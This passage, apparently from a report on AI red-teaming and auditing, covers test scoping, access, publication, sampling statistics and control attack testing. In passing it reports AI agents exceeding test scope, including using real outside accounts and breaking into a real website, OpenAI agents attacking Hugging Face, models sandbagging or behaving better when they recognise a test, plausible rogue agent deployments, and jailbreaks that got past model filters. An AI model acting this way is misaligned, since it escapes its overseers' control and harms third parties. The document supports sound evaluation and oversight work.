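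In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, people spent between thirty minutes and two weeks testing. Short sessions let an organiser recruit many people with different backgrounds. Longer ones let a few people learn the system and combine small weaknesses into a large one, though with diminishing returns. For automated testers, the limit is usually a number of attempts. At the shop, an attacker whose account closes after ten suspicious messages can make fewer attempts than one who can keep opening new accounts. The scope should therefore state how many accounts and messages the testers may use, as well as how many days they have.

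Organisers have recruited members of the public, crowdworkers, licensed professionals and security specialists. Pay in the reviewed exercises ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for an expert. Specialists can be expensive for tests that don't need their judgement, but they can tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would actually work. OpenAI, for instance, asked experts to try their own biological scenarios on a model that answers any request, and to rate how much its answers would help a novice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this as an assessment of the model's abilities rather than red-teaming, but it required a judgement that a crowdworker could hardly make.

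Generalists cost less and may notice problems that an expert in one field would miss. Technically skilled testers can have gaps too. Majumdar and colleagues report that most red-teamers employed by developers have limited proficiency in languages, culture, history, law or ethics. The shop might learn more by giving its two exploration days to someone who has handled customer complaints for ten years than to a second security engineer.

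### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement state what testers may do, what they must leave alone and what should make them stop. Tight rules protect bystanders and keep the test legal, but they also exclude some of what a real attacker would do. If a shop forbids contact with staff, the testers can't find out whether the help desk gives away passwords. Looser rules make the test more realistic but require stronger barriers around it.

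OpenAI (2026) describes two tests in the summer of 2026 that showed how rules can fail when the testers are AI agents. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked agents to break into simulated networks and gave them internet access so they could download tools, as human attackers would. The task listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it included no explicit rules on how the agents could use the internet.

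AISI later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the intended scope. Two involved an OpenAI model, which used real outside accounts and services it did not need for the task. The rest involved models from another developer. AISI considers the missing instruction a possible contributing cause. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

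In the second case, a testing company called Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error gave it to them. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently believing that it was part of the exercise. Because the instructions were clear but didn't match the setup, a manager should check both that the rule is in the instructions and that the environment enforces it.

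Instructions for agents add to the problem. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human testers frequently listed forbidden actions, while those for agents often said that no ethical constraints applied, probably to keep the attacking model from refusing. An agent with that instruction and a live internet connection needs firm technical limits. Someone also needs the authority to halt the test at any hour, and a list of events that require stopping, such as the appearance of a real customer's data.

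### What counts as a finding

If the contract defines a finding as "another customer's address appears in a reply", two people reading the same conversation can agree on whether it qualifies. However, they may ignore a conversation in which the chatbot revealed the street but not the house number. A broader definition, such as "anything that worries the testers", would include this near miss, along with many less interesting results that someone would have to assess. Recording near misses separately is a reasonable compromise, since testers can use them to plan the next attack without inflating the count of successes.

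A red-team report has to be usable by someone who wasn't at the test. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks and product teams develop the fixes, which is one reason to require the exact steps that led to each failure. An open search also needs a rule that a harm may count even if it fits no existing category. Otherwise, a tester who finds a chatbot inventing refund promises may have nowhere to record it on a form that offers only "fraud" and "data loss".

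### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

The wording of a brief can alter the results even when the target and the testers stay the same. Feffer and colleagues tested this with automated red-teaming in a study published in November 2026. They took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and AISI had written for human testers. An AI model rewrote each set for three risk domains (harm to autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of specificity, which produced 45 sets.

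The lowest level named only the domain, such as physical harm. The middle level named a subdomain, such as loss of life, and the highest added one particular harm, such as instructions for making a named poison. For each of the 45 sets, the same attacking model generated 100 prompts and refined them using a fixed method. The researchers ran these prompts against five main target models, all with open weights, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Some responses failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 to analyse. Another AI model scored each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack.

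| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names only the risk domain | 18.3% |
| Names a subdomain | 16.1% |
| Names one particular harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defines the harm explicitly | 15.1% |
| No explicit definition | 18.7% |

The averages for specificity hide differences between domains. For autonomy, success fell from 19.2% with the broadest instructions to 18.9% and then 15.3% as they became more specific. For physical harm, it fell from 14.6% to 13.1% and then 12.5%. The most specific instructions did best only for psychological harm, at 22.7%, compared with 16.0% at the middle level and 20.7% at the broadest. On the largest target model, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, but more specific ones succeeded only about 5%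 of the time. The researchers suggest that naming a severe harm made the model refuse.

A statistical model then separated the effect of the risk domain from that of the target model. In the fitted model, a difference of one standard deviation between risk domains changed the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by a factor of about 1.24, and a difference of one standard deviation between target models changed them by about 1.31. For a test with a 17% success rate, these factors would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

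Feffer and colleagues conclude that choosing what to look for matters nearly as much as choosing which model to test, and that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without seeing the instructions behind it. The second conclusion holds up better than the first, because the five main targets came from only two model families and a wider selection might have differed far more. The factor of 1.24 also reflects both which harms the models resist best and how people ask for them. If a client chooses a harm that models resist well, the attack success rate may be low even though the product is no safer than its competitors.

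The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than those for specificity. The researchers assigned the domain and the level of specificity, but the examples and definitions came with the five original templates, so a template with examples may have done better for some other reason. The results for length are also observational. Together, the four properties in the table explained only about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the domain, the template and the target raised this to about 10%.

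The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a proprietary frontier model, which succeeded more often than the original model when attacking and was successfully attacked less often. The results are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one small model. However, a single AI judge decided what counted as success, and a different judge might have produced different rates. No people took part in the attacks, so it is not known how much human testers would respond to the same changes in wording.

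For a client, the experiment's most important limit is that every instruction named a harm, at least broadly. The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded but did not count discoveries of harms that nobody had named, and a method that succeeds often may keep producing the same kind of failure. The results are therefore no evidence that a brief full of examples would suit open search, and examples might even draw testers towards what the client already knows.

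Rewriting a brief takes little work, so a sensible client would use more than one. The manager could tell one tester to "find ways the chatbot could harm a customer", give another a precise account of the address fraud, and ask for both sets of results along with the instructions.

### Who chooses and pays the testers

A scope that looks generous can still give outsiders little freedom. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that testing the most capable models depends on companies choosing to work with outside evaluators. Even without interfering in any test, a developer that selects its own testers can favour organisations that are easy to work with or that specialise in risks it already handles well.

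Testers who are independent of the developer can still face questions about their motives. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members worried about AI catastrophe. Such ties aren't evidence that a result is wrong, but they are worth disclosing, as is funding from a developer, because both could affect which risks a tester thinks are worth looking for.

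OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline. It promises that no payment depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor OpenAI, but an assessor who hopes to be hired for the next model still has a reason to avoid a dispute. METR relies on donations instead, although developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

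Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls donations unpredictable and too small, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. Testers would then depend less on the developer whose model they are testing. The industry would still provide the money, so someone outside it should decide who gets the grants. Public funding would avoid this dependence on the industry, but a former official who helped set up the US government's AI safety effort in 2023 wrote in Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the effort's evaluation team had neither the money nor the access to work inside the leading companies.

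### What outside testers get to see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They add that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A developer and a tester could therefore both accept the rule and still disagree about what it requires.

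Testers who can only chat with a model can see when it gives a harmful answer, but chat access is much less useful for explaining a harmless one. The model may lack the ability to give a harmful answer, may have refused, or may have recognised the test. To help distinguish these cases, OpenAI has given some testers versions with fewer safeguards and let others read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. This reasoning can reveal that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability.

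Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators now need even deeper access because models can increasingly tell a test from real use and may behave better when they notice one. It wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's internal workings as well as its words. The argument is strong for tests of whether a model is hiding something. It matters less for the shop, which can check its order database to see whether a thief has changed an address.

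METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR could not have judged this well by talking to a public chatbot, because the risk also depends on what the agents can access inside the company and who monitors them.

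How much access outside evaluators should have to an AI company became a public dispute in November 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

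One of the four, Apollo Research, disclosed that its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that they have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally.

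How much these limits matter depends on what the assessor wants to learn. An assessor who wants to know how a particular monitoring system works can ask in advance to speak to its designers. Someone searching for unlisted risks doesn't know whom to ask, and the employee who knows of a problem may be someone nobody thought to approve. That employee may also hesitate to speak if the company has to be part of the conversation. Von Arx's objection is therefore convincing for a search for new risks, though the same access may be enough to test a named control.

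### Who controls publication

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work. They also classify the outputs of unreleased models, and anything an assessor creates or discovers by using those models, as confidential. OpenAI says its review protects confidential information and checks accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after this review. But an assessor bound by such terms does not fully meet the definition of an independent tester, because the developer can withhold approval.

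One example of that power is from October 2025, when METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to estimate the dangers of its open-weight models. Before publication, OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison with an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper, saying that unreleased drafts were confidential. METR made the change and said its conclusions stayed the same. The edit was small, but the public knows about it only because METR disclosed it. For its 2026 assessment of four companies, METR let each company approve which private evidence could appear but gave none of them editorial control. This arrangement is better, but readers still can't check the evidence that a company held back.

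Legal requirements are beginning to replace some of this goodwill. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028 an Illinois law will require developers of the most advanced models to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It also describes a proposal to grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how much confidence they can support. A developer could still obey the Illinois law without widening the scope of any red-teaming.

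### Legal protection for testers

Testers also need permission to attack a system. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to include their closed models in the instruction experiment, but received no reply and left those models out. Apart from one proprietary model family they had authority to use, they could test only models whose licences allowed it, and the licences of various open-weight models forbid this kind of evaluation. Published red-teaming as a whole may be similarly skewed towards systems whose owners don't object.

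Open search carries more legal risk than a commissioned test of one control. A tester who follows an unexpected lead may reach a system that the contract doesn't cover, and breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries. Some researchers will drop even a promising lead for this reason. A client can reduce the risk with a safe harbour, a written promise not to sue testers or close their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the stated rules.

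The promise covers only what the client controls. The shop's manager can authorise attacks on her own filter and order database, but the language model belongs to a supplier, whose terms may forbid the prompts she is paying for. She also needs the supplier's written permission. She should settle in advance whether the testers may tell the supplier about a flaw. Other shops probably use the same model, and a strict confidentiality clause would leave them exposed to that flaw.

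### Two scopes for the shop's chatbot

Under both scopes below, the shop and its supplier authorise the work in writing, and the testers' fee does not depend on the result. The testers work on a copy of the system that has invented customers and no connection to the live system. They may publish their findings 60 days after reporting them, and the shop may remove only personal data and the working details of an attack.

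| Choice | Testing a control | Open search |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a stranger make the chatbot reveal or change another customer's delivery address? | What harm could the chatbot cause besides fraud and loss of personal data? |
| Target | The chatbot, filter, customer login and order database | The chatbot, everything it can read or change, and the work of staff who rely on it |
| People to imitate | A thief with his own account who knows the victim's name and one recent purchase | Any customer, employee or courier, honest or not |
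| Harms | Disclosure or unauthorised change of an address | None named in advance |
| Access | A customer account for three days, then the filter's rules and logs as well | The chatbot's instructions, its permissions, the test logs and any employee willing to talk |
| Time and budget | Six days, ten accounts and 5,000 automated messages | Two days, with the shop's list of known risks withheld until the second |
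| Testers | A security tester and a specialist in attacks on language models | An experienced complaints handler and a tester who has not worked on the filter |
| Rules | No contact with staff; stop and telephone the manager if real customer data appears | Staff may decline to talk; change direction freely; stop and telephone the manager if real customer data appears |
| Finding | The database confirms that the address is correct or has changed; near misses go in a separate list | A plausible harm, with an example and an account of who would suffer, even if it happened once and fits no category |

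## Auditing whether known controls exist and operate

The shop set aside one of its ten testing days for the access records, which cover the six permitted employees and the manager's quarterly checks. These controls are small, but an auditor would examine them in the same stages that an accounting firm would use for a large AI developer.

### From criteria to opinion

The auditor starts with criteria, the statements against which he will judge the evidence. "Only people who need access have it" is too vague, because two auditors could look at the same accounts and disagree. The shop could instead adopt three criteria: only the six named employees have accounts, the manager compares every account with the list of names within ten days of the end of each quarter, and the shop closes a departing employee's account within one working day.

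Audit criteria can come from a law, a published standard or the organisation's own policy. The safety frameworks of AI developers are often a poor source because their commitments are too vague for an auditor to record a breach. Stelling and colleagues found that most of these frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions such as pausing development.

Next, the auditor lists the controls that are supposed to meet each criterion, who performs them, how often, and what record they leave. At the shop, he might find that nobody tells the IT contractor when an employee leaves. Then no control meets the third criterion, and he can report the gap without checking any records.

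He then tests the design of each control by asking whether it would meet the criterion if everyone carried it out exactly as described. He usually does this with a walkthrough, following one case from start to finish. Suppose he sits with the manager during a quarterly check, and she works from a spreadsheet of six names that she keeps herself. If a contractor created a seventh account in the spring, it would never appear there. Even a full set of signed checks would not show that the control meets the criterion, so it makes sense to test a control's design before its operation.

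Suppose the shop fixes this by exporting the accounts directly from the system. A year later, the auditor can test whether the control operated. He can ask staff about it, watch them do it, inspect the records or redo the check himself. Asking gives the weakest evidence, since people tend to describe what they are supposed to do. The strongest evidence comes from redoing the check, which means comparing the accounts as they stood on 30 June with the six names and seeing whether the result matches the one the manager signed.

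If the September check is missing because the manager was on holiday, the auditor records an exception. He then has to find out whether anyone covered for her, whether an unauthorised account existed in the meantime and, if so, what its owner did with it. The answers affect how serious the exception is, but they don't cancel it. He also may not replace the September check with one that has a complete record.

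Finally, the auditor gives an opinion. An unqualified opinion means that the controls met the criteria in all important respects. A qualified opinion means that they did so except for a named problem, and an adverse opinion means that the problems were too serious or widespread for a qualified one. If the auditor couldn't get enough evidence, he disclaims an opinion. The shop missed one check in four, so it should probably expect a qualified opinion.

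### A single date or a whole period

Technology companies often show customers a SOC 2 report, which follows rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Independent accountants use the institute's Trust Services Criteria to assess controls over an organisation's information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report must cover security, and the company decides which of the other four to include, if any.

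A Type 1 SOC 2 report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. A Type 1 report dated 30 June on the shop could be favourable and correct even if the September check later went missing, which only a Type 2 report covering September would reveal.

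Even a Type 2 report goes out of date. If the period it covers ended in December and a customer reads it in August, it contains no evidence about the eight months in between. Companies often cover those months with a letter from management stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor hasn't tested that claim.

The customer also needs to read the description of the system, which the company writes. A developer could describe the service that customers use and leave out the computers on which it trains its models. The AICPA is revising the Trust Services Criteria, which it opened for comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it also proposed changes to the criteria for describing the system.

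ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to handle AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. It must also go through a list of reference controls and justify each one it includes or leaves out.

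A certification body first checks whether the organisation is ready and then whether it has put the system into practice. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The auditors' evidence comes from a few visits, and the customer usually sees only the certificate, without the individual tests, so a three-year certificate is not necessarily stronger evidence than a six-month SOC 2 report. The standard sets no limit on how harmful a model may be. A company could hold every required meeting and review and still release a model that gives dangerous advice, if it had followed its own process for deciding that the risk was acceptable.

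A newer product combines an audit with technical tests. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced that they would pair SOC 2 with a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call the combination the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It includes quarterly retesting, which should help with products that change too quickly for an annual audit.

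### How much a clean sample proves

A large developer may have too many records for an auditor to check them all. Suppose 300 accounts can reach a model's weights, and somebody is supposed to confirm each quarter that each account's owner still needs access, which makes 1,200 reviews a year. If the auditor redoes 25 of them and finds nothing wrong, some of the other 1,175 could still have failed.

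Let *f* be the unknown share of reviews that failed. If the auditor picks one at random, the chance that it is sound is 1 − *f*. If he picks *n* independently, the chance that all of them are sound is 1 − *f* multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Items sampled, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
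|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With 25 clean reviews, the auditor can't rule out a failure rate of 11%, or about 135 of the 1,200. With 59, the limit falls to about 5%, or 60 reviews. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same rates, which is useful when reading someone else's report. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, at least 95% of such samples would contain a failure. The chance that the true rate is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

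A single failure raises the limit from 11% to about 18% in a sample of 25, and from 5% to about 8% in a sample of 59. To get back to 5%, the auditor would need a sample of 93 with no more than that one failure. The auditor also has to choose the sample size in advance, because sampling until the results look good biases them in the control's favor.

The formula assumes that every review has the same chance of selection, so the developer can't choose the 25, and the auditor can't take them all from one conscientious team or one quiet week. The list the auditor draws from must also be complete. For example, automated backup accounts may be able to read the weights even though no person logs in to them, and if they aren't on the list, no sample will include them, however large it is.

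The auditor must also be able to recognise a failure. If a reviewer approved 300 accounts in two minutes without reading them, every record will still have a tick in the right box. If the auditor would notice only half of such failures, a sample of 59 items with no failures found leaves open a failure rate of almost 10%, twice the limit that would apply if he noticed them all.

When the sample is a large part of the total, the formula sets the upper limit on failures too high. Suppose only 40 reviews took place, and 25 chosen at random were all sound. A direct calculation rules out three or more failures among the 40 at the same confidence, whereas the formula would allow four.

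For model weights, though, even a 1% failure rate isn't very reassuring, since a thief needs only one account that should have been closed. It is better to have software compare all 300 accounts with the staff records and keep the auditor's time for what software can't easily settle, such as whether the list of accounts is complete and whether the people on it need access.

### What the records can reveal

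If a red team attacks the weights for three weeks in May and fails, the developer learns that its defences held against that team in May, but not whether someone had switched off an alarm for most of February. An audit that covers February can find such a lapse.

Audits can also establish who is responsible for a control. Red-teamers who get in through a former employee's account show that the account was open, but not whether the employee's manager, the personnel department or the security team should have closed it. An auditor may find that each of them thought it was somebody else's job. Unless the developer decides whose job it is, it will close the account the red team used and leave the next former employee's account open.

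Auditors can't test some controls by attacking the model. For example, a developer might require a senior manager to read the test results before the company releases a model. If she signs the form without reading them, the released model may look the same to someone prompting it. An auditor can compare the time of her signature with the time the results arrived and ask her what she read. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors examine release checklists, decision records and logs of problems that staff reported to their superiors, and interview staff about how decisions are made in practice. They also recommend repeating a sample of the developer's own model tests, because a record that a test took place doesn't establish that the test was good.

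### A working control against the wrong threat

Suppose the developer's access reviews are flawless, so every account belongs to a current employee who needs it. A criminal then takes over one employee's laptop and copies the weights through her account. The reviews were designed to remove people who no longer needed access, and they did. Even a fully accurate audit of the reviews wouldn't have warned anyone about this theft.

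The US retailer Target had a similar experience in 2013. In November and December, intruders stole about 40 million card numbers from its tills and also took contact details and other personal information for up to 70 million people. Its chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, said afterwards that the company had been certified in September under the payment card industry's security standard.

The certificate covered how Target protected card data, including requirements for firewalls, encryption, access and monitoring. It didn't assess the security of Target's suppliers, and the intruders got in with a login stolen from one of them, a heating and refrigeration company. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach*, a 2014 report by staff of the US Senate's commerce committee, concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems from the rest of its network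 and to act on several automatic warnings about the attack.

A certificate aimed at the wrong threat explains only part of the breach. It fits the route in through a small supplier, but the card standard did require monitoring, so the certificate was supposed to cover how Target handled the warnings it ignored. Either the assessors missed a weakness in the monitoring, or the monitoring failed in the weeks after they left. Either way, a customer in October 2013 who took the certificate to mean "Target is secure" would have been wrong.

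Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone treats a finding about one part of an organisation as if it applied to the whole. They describe four ways this can happen at an AI developer. The auditor may examine a well-behaved public model while a riskier one runs inside the company. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe when combined. And a company may protect its public product well while leaving the stored weights exposed. The last is a realistic worry because at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

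### A proposal for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes an audit meant to avoid these errors. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy chief who runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. Outside experts would use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover the most capable models and those up to a year behind them, and would examine the whole company, including its computers and decision-making.

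The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as fraud or help with a biological weapon
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of weights
- harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence

Brundage and colleagues checked these categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The categories covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or that did little harm. This is good evidence that the list fits the harms reported so far, but not much evidence about harms that haven't happened yet or that nobody recognised as incidents. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately left out slow social changes, such as people losing skills because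 they rely on AI.

Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how thoroughly the auditors investigated and what they accepted without verifying.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, some private documents and interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
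| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, training and testing records, and interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
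| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers in their scope and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and that the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if large investments began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the highest levels.

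The levels are useful mainly because they make auditors state their assumptions. At AAL-2, for instance, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. These assumptions are close to the conditions for the sampling formula above, and a client can ask what supports them. Both could fail if the company knows which records an auditor usually requests. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't call this an audit.

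### Freedom to follow a lead

An auditor with a fixed scope may notice a serious problem outside it and have no right to look further. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to adjust the scope during the audit and to choose their own methods and measures. A company that sets a narrow scope can keep its promise to have an audit while leaving a critical risk unexamined. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

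However, they also recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. This prevents auditors from adjusting a test until it produces the result they or the company want. A contract can still meet both demands by fixing the tests of known controls in advance and giving the auditor spare days, and a right to request more records, to investigate anything unexpected. The report should keep the planned tests separate from the improvised ones, because the sampling formula doesn't apply to records an auditor chose for looking suspicious.

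Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. Once a measure becomes a target, companies may improve the measure instead of the safety it was meant to track. Standards also take years to change, while AI systems can change in months. But if the rules are too loose, companies will look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals fixed while letting the methods change, and creating an oversight body that inspects auditors and can revoke their credentials. The US created such a body for financial auditors after the auditor of Enron, an energy company, failed to stop a massive accounting fraud.

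They would also have an audit's conclusions expire automatically when something important changes, such as the model version or its filter settings. This is a sensible answer to the problem of SOC 2 reports going out of date, although nobody has yet agreed on how large a change should count. They still consider minimally structured red-teaming essential, because it can find new kinds of failure that a standard audit would miss.

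### Audits since the proposal

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work among the first AAL-1 audits. The review came before the proposal, and METR employees helped write the proposal, so this classification isn't independent. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI planned some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a large-scale auditor.

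There is little public evidence of completed audits since then. METR's 2026 assessment of four developers came close because it drew on private company information, but it mainly concerned rogue AI agents rather than whether a list of controls had worked throughout a stated period.

Political support has come faster. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should have four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The internal team matters because most companies had promised little internal auditing before. Seven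 of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got 0% for internal audit.

The accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the accord does leave these points open.

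In December the companies agreed that each must hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor who starts in January could examine the design of the controls fairly soon, but a report on six months of operation under the new standards couldn't appear before August 2027.

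## Attacking known controls in AI products and security programmes

An auditor who samples 59 of the shop's conversations and finds that the filter handled every one correctly has learned how it treats ordinary customers. If the filter misses one phrasing in ten thousand, an honest customer may never use that phrasing, but a thief can keep changing his wording until he finds it, and can then use it every time. A control can therefore correctly pass an audit and still fail within an afternoon of deliberate attack. A control attack test measures how hard it is to find such a failure.

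### From claim to retest

The test starts with a claim that could be false. The shop's scope already contains one: a stranger who knows a customer's name and one recent purchase cannot make the chatbot reveal or change her delivery address. Anthropic published something similar for the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. It listed activities that the filters should always block, such as developing ransomware, and others that they should allow, such as fixing a known bug. Between these are two categories of work that helps both attackers and defenders. The filters should block one category for now and the other only in part. A list like this lets testers and the developer agree on what counts as a failure before they find one.

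The client then fixes the attackers' resources and a pass threshold. It makes more sense to set the threshold as an amount of effort, because requiring that nobody ever gets in is useless if every system eventually breaks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that every system the UK AI Security Institute tested was vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The shop's threshold could be that testers with ten accounts and 5,000 messages obtain no confirmed address in six days.

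Testers also have to set the scoring rules first. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells such tests, has its graders score the user's request before they read the model's reply, because a dangerous reply makes an innocent question look worse. The graders also count a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. For example, a shop filter that blocked every message containing a street name would keep addresses secret, but it would also stop customers from correcting their own.

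After the attack, the client repairs what failed and the testers attack again. They should repeat the successful attack and, knowing how the repair works, try new variations, since the repair may block only the original attack. They should also run a set of ordinary requests to see how the repair affects honest users.

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's filters. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one, all of which weaker models could also do. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.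 Government testers examined the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report and is a poor guide to how the filter will handle new techniques. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in describing the bypass as minor, although the government's retest gives its account some outside support.

To settle arguments about how severe a jailbreak is, Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. This is better than counting jailbreaks, which gives trivial and serious ones the same weight. However, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors, so the same failure scores lower as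 other companies' models catch up.

*Security Stress Test*, an analysis of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research non-profit FAR.AI, points out that nobody can patch copies of a downloadable model after its release. Testing meant to lead to repairs therefore has to happen before such a model is released.

### Anthropic's paid attackers

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack an earlier set of filters, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two exercises in which participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

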